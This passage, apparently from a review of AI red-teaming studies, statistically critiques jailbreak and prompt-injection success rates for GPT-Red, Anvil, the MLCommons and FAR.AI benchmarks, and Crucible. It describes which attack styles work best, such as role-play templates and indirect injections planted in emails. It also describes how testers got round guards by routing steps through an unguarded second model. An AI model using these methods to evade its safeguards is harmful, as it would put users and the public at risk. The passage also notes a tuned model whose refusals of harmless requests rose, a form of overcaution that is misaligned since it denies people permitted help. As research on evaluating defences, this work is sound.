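| Child safety | 750 | 161 (10.8%) | 77 (5.2%) | 75 (5.0%) |
| All | 7,826 | 902 (5.8%) | 426 (2.7%) | 1,282 (8.2%) |

The order of the models doesn't depend on the sizes of the categories. Averaging the ten category rates gives 5.6% for Opus 4.8, 2.5% for Fable 5 and 7.3% for Fable 5.1.

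However, the ranking could depend on whether one counts attempts or goals. Each goal had one TAP attempt and one PAP attempt, and the table doesn't show how often both succeeded. Fable 5.1's 685 TAP successes and 597 PAP successes could cover between 685 goals (8.8%) and 1,282 goals (16.4%). This overlaps with Opus 4.8's range of 8.5% to 11.5%. Fable 5's range is 5.0% to 5.4%, so it has the lowest attack success rate of the three by either count.

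### Checking the claims about categories

Some differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. In cybersecurity, attacks succeeded 134 times on Opus 4.8, 17 times on Fable 5.1 and four times on Fable 5. A company choosing a model for security work would therefore care little that Opus 4.8 has a lower overall attack success rate than Fable 5.1.

Other claims are weaker. Franco calls Fable 5.1 the strongest of the three on child safety, but attacks succeeded 75 times against it and 77 times against Fable 5, in about 1,494 attempts each. At these counts, two equally robust models would typically differ by about 12. Franco also reports that Fable 5 leads in nine of the ten categories, but the table supports only eight. On information and politics, attacks succeeded 41 times against Fable 5 and 37 times against Opus 4.8, a difference that could also easily be chance.

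The child safety totals are nearly equal because two large changes offset each other. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, TAP's successes fell from 76 to 41, while PAP's rose from 1 to 34. The fall under TAP, from 10.2% to 5.5% of about 747 goals, is too large to be sampling noise. If the goals are independent, two equally robust models would differ by that much in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The fall is 46%, although one passage in the study describes the figure as having "more than halved".

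TAP succeeded on 8.75% of goals against Fable 5.1 and PAP on 7.63%, although the study also describes PAP as the strongest attack on that model. PAP sends only one prompt per goal, so it may well be the more efficient method.

The models mostly differ in their weakest subcategories. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on developing software exploits (21.9%), where the other two models had almost no failures. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). The highest of 165 subcategory rates is usually somewhat inflated by chance. But even if psychological manipulation were the smallest subcategory, with 56 attempts on 28 goals, the 95% interval for its rate would start above 30%.

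### A new attacker for the newest model

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared fairly directly because both faced the same attacker, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Fable 5.1 faced a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, so the rise from 2.72% to 8.19% involves a change in both the target and the attacker.

Franco gives three reasons to think that the attacker doesn't fully explain the results. First, the two attackers are similar in size and origin. Second, a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, but TAP had fewer child-safety successes. Third, a better attacker should help all methods about equally, but the success rate rose 18-fold under PAP, from 0.42% to 7.63%, and much less under TAP.

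The last argument is the weakest because PAP gets one try, so its result depends heavily on how well the attacker writes that prompt. TAP can recover from a poor prompt by trying others, so a better writer may make less difference. Still, an 18-fold rise is a lot to attribute to a newer attacker of similar size. Franco considers the direction of the change well supported but its size uncertain, and says running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question.

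In the TAP round with the new attacker, that model also served as the scorer, which decides when to stop a search. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the responses flagged in that round, compared with 54–60% of those flagged for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If the scorer stops a search at a response that the panel later rejects, the goal counts as a failure, although another prompt might have worked. The old scorer probably ended more searches this way, which would make Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look safer than they would have with the new one.

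A stricter scorer can also miss more real successes, which would lower the measured attack success rate and might account for part of its fall in the child safety category. To separate these effects, Franco would need to run the same attacker and scorer against all three models.

### How many judges have to agree

The panel's five judges differed widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged responses, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Franco kept each judge's verdict, so the study can report the success rate under every possible rule for combining them.

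| Judges who must find the response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (used in the main results) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the safest model under every rule. Opus 4.8 ranks below Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough to count a response, and above it when the rule requires three or more. Both rankings are valid because lenient rules include many borderline responses, while strict rules count only the clearest ones.

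Franco says that moving from four votes to five reduces each model's rate by a similar factor, but in the table the rate falls by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8 and only 2.0 for Fable 5.1. Franco also notes that the ratio of Fable 5.1's rate to Fable 5's grows from 2.2 to 5.0 as the rule gets stricter, and takes this as a sign that the extra successes are real. They may be, but the new scorer seems to have forwarded fewer borderline responses, which would produce the same pattern.

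An earlier version of the study, which used three judges and a majority rule, reported 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5 across all attack methods. The current version reports 1,315 and 620. TAP's success rate against Opus 4.8 on child safety fell from 27.6% to 18.6%, apparently only because the judging panel changed. This 9-point drop is about as large as the difference between the two models in this category under the current panel.

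### Empty responses and missed successes

Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the matched attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. An empty response can't count as harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates for just the answered attempts.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
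| PAP, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost disappears under TAP. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage there comes largely from declining to answer. The differences remain under PAP.

But declining to answer is a defence, so the rate over all attempts is a better measure of how often harmful content gets out. For Fable 5 under TAP, that rate is 5.0%. The answered-only rates are also calculated over different sets of goals. Fable 5 gave no answer in almost half of its TAP attempts, and the goals it did answer may have been the more ambiguous ones.

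Some of the empty responses may be technical faults rather than blocks by a guard, and those faults don't belong in the denominator. The study also can't show whether Fable 5 was sensible or overcautious, because it tested only harmful goals.

Harmful responses that the scorer missed could also change the totals, because the panel never saw them. Fable 5 returned text in about 8,800 of the matched attempts, and the scorer marked roughly 8,000 of these as harmless. If 1% of those were harmful, the true count would be about 80 higher than the reported 426.

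Human reviewers have not checked the verdicts on a large scale either. In a small, manually reviewed sample of Fable 5.1's responses to PAP, about a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker wanted. A reviewer who read only the opening lines would have wrongly counted them as failed attacks.

### Fixed prompts for cyber misuse

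In September 2026, Scale AI, which red-teams models for developers and other clients, tested six models with fixed prompts instead of an adaptive attacker (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). People wrote the 1,849 single-message prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language-model judge counted a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

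The highest attack success rate was 44%, for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Every model faced the same prompts, so these differences can't come from a change of attacker. But fixed prompts don't adapt after a refusal, so a rate below 1% may be a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

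A rate below 1% also means at most 18 violations, or about two in each capability category on average. Those counts are enough to distinguish these two models from the one at 44%, but too small to identify each one's weakest category. Crossing the eight categories with the 20 tactics would leave only about 12 prompts per combination, even for the worst model.

Oathout and colleagues also propose grading severity with two scores. Graders first score what the user asked for, before they read the response, because a harmless answer can make a malicious prompt look innocent. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user given working code only has to find a target, whereas a user given an explanation also has to write the code.

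The two scores together determine whether a finding is medium, high or critical. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Franco's panel gives a single verdict on whether the response is harmful. Scale's 44% also comes from a yes-or-no rule, so by itself it doesn't separate medium findings from critical ones.

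The grading method also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To test for this, Scale writes requests on the same topic at four levels of risk and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A test like this could help explain Fable 5's empty responses. Such testing matters particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

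Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having experts judge whether the result is dangerous. The published rates come from single messages scored by an automated judge, so they cover a narrower risk than those tests would.

### Comparing attacks with plain requests

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, reports as its main result the *resilience gap*, which is the rate of unsafe responses under attack minus the rate for plain requests. This separates the effect of an attack from what a model would have answered anyway, which Franco's category table and Scale's headline rates do not do.

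They tested eight open-weight models with 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and then transformed every request with 11 known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the transformed ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) had reported a gap of 19.81 points for an earlier version of the test, which used 1,200 requests on 39 unnamed open-weight models.

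| Hazard | Plain requests, 2026 | Under attack, 2026 | Gap in points, 2026 | Gap in points, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 | 19.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 | 23.5 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% | 11.6 | 22.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.3% | 16.9% | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 9.6 | 18.2 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 8.6 | 22.3 |
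| Defamation | 11.5% | 19.7% | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 | 25.7 |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.9 | 21.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% | 2.0 | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 | 6.4 |

The gap and the success rate can rank categories differently. In 2026, intellectual property had the highest success rate under attack, but violent crimes had the largest gap because models nearly always refused the plain requests. Between the two versions, hate fell from the largest gap to the eighth largest of these 11 categories, while violent crimes rose from eighth to first. The only stable positions were weapons in second place and self-harm and sexual content at the bottom.

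Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller overall gap as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Their choice of requests also affects the results. They kept requests that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 trial models, favoured those that most models handled safely, and had two people pick 24 for each hazard. The baseline samples are also small. The 1.6% rate for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192.

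The gap was much larger for small models than for large ones. It averaged about 21 points for the three models with up to 31 billion parameters, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the transformed requests, or gave answers that the judge could not decode.

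An average over 11 attacks also understates what a determined person could do, because that person could choose the attack that works best. A model with no gap on average may still be vulnerable to one of the attacks. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that wrap the request in a set format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues had already noted that weak attacks dilute the effect of strong ones when every attack counts equally.

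The judge is a bigger problem. On human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any mix of safe and unsafe responses, but it flagged only 18.65% in the full run. Using those rates to correct the benchmark's result would therefore give a negative number. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than those in the full run, where the judge's error rates are unknown.

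The gap is also less certain because, as Maple and colleagues report, responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If the judge flags harmless responses as harmful more often when they are responses to attacks, some of the gap will come from the judge and not from the models.

### Where the campaigns agree and conflict

Encodings and ciphers performed poorly in both the AI4I study and the MLCommons benchmark, but results for role-play were inconsistent. The h4rm3l family, which included fixed role-play templates, almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while role-play and templates were the most effective category in the MLCommons benchmark. The most likely reason is that MLCommons tested open-weight models, some of them small. Differences in the templates and judges could also contribute.

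Child safety was Opus 4.8's worst category in the AI4I study, while child sexual exploitation had the lowest rate under attack in the MLCommons benchmark. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the AI4I category also includes evading age checks, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 19.8% of the time. Comparing the two campaigns' rates would require testing both on the same attack goals, or at least using the same subcategories.

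The campaigns also differ in what they publish. Franco gives counts for every model and category but no confidence intervals, though readers can calculate these from the counts. MLCommons publishes hazard rates only for all eight models combined. Maple and colleagues explain that 24 requests per hazard are too few to report each model separately, and that any margin of error they could give would leave out the judge's mistakes. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish these once it can attach margins of error.

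## Results from developers, leaderboards and public platforms

A developer can attack its own models before release, with as much computing power as it can spare and no risk of a suspended account. It also chooses which results to publish. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an automated attacker that had outperformed people, and both based the claim on several measures that are easy to confuse.

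### GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to find *prompt injections*, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore the ones it should follow. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. In an indirect one, an attacker plants it in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, training at the same time as a varied group of defender models. It earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still completing their original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could have earned the full reward by refusing everything. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. OpenAI says the improving defenders forced GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, though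 the experiments on attackers described earlier gave conflicting results on whether joint training has this effect.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same indirect-injection scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. These rates depend on how many attempts each side made per scenario, which OpenAI doesn't state. If all the scenarios were equally hard, an attacker with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would succeed in 13% of them with ten attempts at each and in 84% with 130. GPT-Red may well be much more skilful than the people, but a difference in the number of attempts could also explain some or all of the gap.

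Another test used ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red stole data in more of the tasks, and used fewer tokens, than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI prompted GPT-5.5 to act as the attacker. The comparison is meant to show what GPT-Red's special training added, but ten tasks can show only a large effect. For example, if GPT-Red had succeeded in nine tasks and GPT-5.5 in six of the same nine, they would have differed on three tasks. If two equally good attackers differed on three tasks, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time.

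The third and lowest figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines this kind of rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender. The 0.05% can't be compared with the 84%, which counted scenarios rather than queries and came from a different target and type of injection. If GPT-Red had sent 2,000 queries in every scenario and found one working attack in each, its rate per query would have been 0.05% even though it had succeeded in every scenario.

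### A defender trained on its attacker

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write injections for the training of GPT-5.6, but did not update GPT-Red's weights against the new model. OpenAI measured attack success in scenarios it had kept out of training, so GPT-5.6 could not simply have memorised the answers. However, it had already learned to resist the kinds of injection GPT-Red tended to write.

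The 0.05% rate is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence about attackers that use other methods. OpenAI's other results suggest that the difference could be large. One family of direct injections, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports only that its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. On a benchmark of known injections in search results and function calls, Sol resisted 91.0% of attacks, up from 42.3% for GPT-5.1. Sol's 9% failure rate on that benchmark is still 180 times as high as 0.05%, though part of the gap may be because these injections were indirect.

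Sol did not improve much against jailbreaks either. OpenAI tested it without its production safeguards, using multi-turn attacks from internal red-teaming, and found it about as robust as GPT-5.5.

A more demanding test would be to freeze GPT-5.6, train GPT-Red further against it, and measure the success rate again. OpenAI has done something similar by continuing the self-play. It reports that this found new threats that break existing models, and that further training made the models more robust to them.

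A model tuned against a fixed test can score better on that test than on new questions of the same kind. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had an AI agent repair a small open model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could check its progress on 338 questions any number of times, and it had to keep refusals of harmless requests within five percentage points of the starting level. The version it chose met that limit on the 338 questions but exceeded it on 337 new ones, where refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 7%. Harmful answers remained rare, at 1 verdict in 663.

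### Anvil against human testers

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by the end of the year, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it met the goal on October 6 and announced the result on October 19. In mid-November it published a longer account on its Safeguards blog, under the name Anvil, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised on November 13 in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

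Anvil is built on Claude and runs many attacks in parallel. Anthropic compared it with the people who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers in bounties between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of the classifiers, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

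The 24 trials are not independent. Each question appears three times, and an attacker that beats people on a question under one generation of a guard will probably beat them on it under the next, because the generations have much in common. The interval therefore has to be wider, as it does for repeated attempts at the same goal. If the three results for a question always agreed, there would be only eight independent results. The Wilson interval runs from 80% to 99% for 23 wins in 24 trials, and from 68% to 100% for eight wins in eight.

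Even eight results would be strong evidence that Anvil did better on questions like these, since it would win all eight only once in 256 times if the two sides were equally good. How much better is harder to tell, because in some combinations people's results were easy to beat. In one of the bounties, people worked for 430 hours over seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others. On the remaining four, any substantial leak would have been enough for Anvil to win.

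Anvil also had some advantages. Researchers can give it strategies to start from, and if those came from earlier bounties, it could build on what people had already found. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. Outsiders normally see only whether a guard blocked them, and Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments suggest that richer feedback can cut the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of ten or more. These advantages matter a good deal if someone reads the result as a comparison between human and machine ability, but not if the aim is to find faults before release.

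People still found a wider variety of attacks. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attempts into 54 kinds of strategy, of which both sides used 30, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The strategies unique to Anvil also scored higher than those unique to people, with a median of 0.65 against 0.38. So Anvil mostly carried out known ideas better, and a company that dropped its human testers would have missed a third of the strategies in these samples.

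### Whether a success counts

Anthropic also tested Anvil on six cybersecurity tasks with each of four guarded models or configurations, making 24 combinations separate from those in biology. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported success in 11. Anthropic required the guarded model to carry out every step. After reading the logs, it rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used a second model with weaker guards, or none, to write or run part of the attack. Anvil succeeded in all 24 under the same rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

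The experts' success rate was 50% by their own count and 9% by Anthropic's. Anthropic's stricter rule makes sense for testing a guard, because help from an unguarded model doesn't show whether the guard works. But a real attacker can use a second model, so the 50% may be the better figure for estimating how much protection the guard gives in practice.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat these experiments with an ordinary Claude account. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards for the model that writes Anvil's attacks, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request.

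### One wait for a first success

Anthropic's guards also protect Claude's hidden reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Anthropic tested them with mathematical, scientific and programming tasks and scored how much of the reasoning each response revealed. Anvil obtained its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many.

Each of those numbers is a single observation. If every request has the same small chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the average wait for a first success is 1/*p* requests, but individual waits vary widely. Under that assumption, a wait of 435 requests gives a 95% confidence interval of about 120 to 17,000 for the true average. For the ratio between the experts' average wait and Anvil's, the interval is about 6 to 9,000. The assumption isn't strictly true, because Anvil learns from its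 failures, but one run's wait is still a poor guide to what a second run would give.

The rest of the data is more convincing. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. In total, Anvil sent about 132,000 requests and the experts sent about 2.04 million. The worst leaks on each side were similarly severe, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

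The experts must also have been running programs, since they took a little over 27 hours to find their first leak and averaged about one request per second in that time. The comparison is therefore between two ways of directing automated attacks.

### Measuring effort instead of success

As with AgenticRed, the number of queries is more informative than the success rate when nearly every attack eventually works. Anvil got a guarded Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the cybersecurity tasks, but it needed many more messages than when the guards were off. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages without the guards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold.

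Anthropic also compared versions of the guard that protects hidden reasoning by the effort an attack required. For Opus 5.5, Anvil needed 2,631 requests before half of its test sessions produced a substantial leak with an early version of the guard, and 9,003 with the current one. For Fable 5.1, the number rose from 1,254 to 3,764. This measure is steadier than the wait for a first success because it depends on many sessions.

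The same upgrades appeared far more effective when Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks. The guard missed 0.4% of them, down from 31.5%, a nearly 80-fold reduction, while an attacker that could adapt needed only about three times as many requests. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic cautions that it made other improvements over the same period, so these declines can't be attributed to Anvil alone.

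### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak (one that works on more than 75% of a domain's goals). The first edition tested four models in five domains, with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost by random search |
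|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |

In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected cost = cost of testing one attack / share of attacks that are universal

About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok, and one in 56 against Gemini. The costs in the table therefore imply roughly $4 to $5 per attack tested, though Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicate attacks. For the two models that withstood every attack, FAR.AI can't divide by the observed share because it is zero. It instead calculates a lower bound of $14,000, much as the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on a success rate when no attack succeeds. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak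 among these combinations.

The leaderboard's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a weaker claim. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes the 75% mark in at least one domain, and most of the jailbreaks from random search passed it in only one.

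Unlike a success rate, a price accounts for the length of the search and the cost of each attempt. It can also be compared with a likely attacker's budget, and even a student can afford $58.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak depends on the attacker at least as much as a success rate does. FAR.AI reports that an expert-guided set of attacks contained roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random set twice its size. The share of attacks that worked therefore rose even more, about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. If each attack costs the same to test, an expert would find a universal jailbreak for about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini, not counting the expert's time. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which could lower the cost further, including for the two models that withstood the attacks it tested.

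Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a provider halves its charges, attacking its model becomes cheaper even though the safeguards are no weaker. The cost of finding a jailbreak also differs from the cost of using it, because once someone posts it online, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

A success rate measures how often attacks get through, which matters to a company that expects thousands of ordinary attempts rather than one prolonged search. It can also be broken down by goal, so developers know what to repair. FAR.AI's domain counts partly serve this purpose. Grok 4.3 had ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, while the other four domains were no better or worse than before. A single price for the whole model would have hidden that improvement. However, the zero for biology calls for some caution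 because the judge had a high miss rate there.

### 700,000 hours of search

According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated searches for universal jailbreaks. About 1,000 of these chips running for a month would provide the same amount of computing.

FAR.AI's price estimates what an attacker would need, whereas this figure is what the developer put in. It measures robustness only when combined with the number and severity of the jailbreaks that the search found. If the search found 700, each took about 1,000 hours on average. If it found none after the last repair, the model withstood a very large effort, at least by this method of search. Constitutional Classifiers++ had a similar limitation, since experts with other tools broke a version that had survived the main programme.

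The card's jailbreak evaluation does report an outcome, the "worst-case defender success rate" at different attacker budgets. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive" and warns that they become more variable at high budgets, because the model and the grader must both perform correctly in every scenario. As with Best-of-N, one false alarm from the grader is enough to make a successful defence count as a failure.

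### People and programs on a public platform

All these comparisons between people and machines come from organisations that set up the contests. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) instead analysed what people chose to do on Crucible, a free public platform where users try to extract hidden strings from protected language models. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

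The paper's main result is a success rate of 69.5% for automated attempts and 47.6% for manual ones. These rates are shares of user–challenge pairs, where all of one user's attempts at one challenge count as a single trial. By that measure, users solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried, but only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automation appeared in 347 pairs, or 5.2% of them, though the paper describes this figure as a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another.

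These are any-of-*K* rates, and *K* differs greatly between manual and automated sessions. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, but that can't be the average for all 868, which would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the platform's total. If the manual average is correct, the automated one is closer to 70. Even then, repetition alone could produce a large gap. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one attempt would succeed in about 8% of eight-attempt sessions and about half of 70-attempt sessions.

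The way sessions were labelled strengthens this link. Sessions with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated from the start, and those with ten or fewer as manual. A user whose script solved a challenge on the third request would probably have been recorded as a manual success. Language models classified many of the less obvious sessions, and a session counted as automated if either model labelled it that way. A pair also counted as automated if any part of the work was automated, even if the user solved the challenge by hand. These mixed pairs made up 187 of the 347 automated pairs and had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

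Users also chose whether to automate. People who can write an attack program probably know more about language models than those who can't, and might have done better by hand as well. They may also be more determined. More than 40% of users never solved a challenge, and many of them may have tried a few prompts and left. The data can't show how those users would have done with a program.

Mulla and colleagues point out a different bias, which comes from the choice of challenge. People rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so automation tends to appear on the harder ones. That would make automation look worse in the pooled rates and manual work look faster. Successful manual solutions did have a shorter median time, 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones.

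Comparing users on the same challenge reduces this second bias. Automated users succeeded at a higher rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall gap doesn't come from a different mix of tasks. But some of these comparisons include only a few automated users, and all of them compare different people who made different numbers of attempts. To measure the effect of automation itself, the platform would have to randomly assign users to work with or without a program, on the same challenges and with the same limit on attempts.

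### Categories, denominators and judges

The sources disclose quite different amounts of what a reader needs in order to interpret their rates.

| Source | Categories | What the main figures count | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Direct and indirect injections | Scenarios (84%) and queries (0.05%) | A grader, using each scenario's own criterion |
| Anvil | Biology, cybersecurity and hidden reasoning | Combinations won, tasks completed, and requests sent | Severity scores, and in cybersecurity also a review of the logs |
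| FAR.AI leaderboard | Five domains, with counts for each model | Attacks that work on over 75% of a domain's goals | A language-model judge tested against human labels |
| Crucible | 30 challenges, with rates for each | User–challenge pairs and single attempts | A match with the hidden string |

Crucible has the most reliable verdicts because every challenge has a planted secret, but its users choose how many attempts to make. Its pooled success rate per attempt also depends heavily on one challenge, where 0.03% of 55,201 attempts succeeded. Excluding that challenge would raise the pooled rate from 1.97% to about 2.6%.

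FAR.AI reports the clearest denominators, since every model faced 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. It also publishes its judge's error rates by domain. Anthropic's cybersecurity results show how much the choice of success criterion can matter, and readers can recalculate them because both counts are public.

OpenAI's figures are the hardest to check. For its later tests with GPT-Red, the company revised the grading of the direct-injection scenarios to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit. Some of GPT-Red's successes during training may therefore have been false. OpenAI could show how many false successes remain by publishing the grader's error rate on GPT-Red's attacks.
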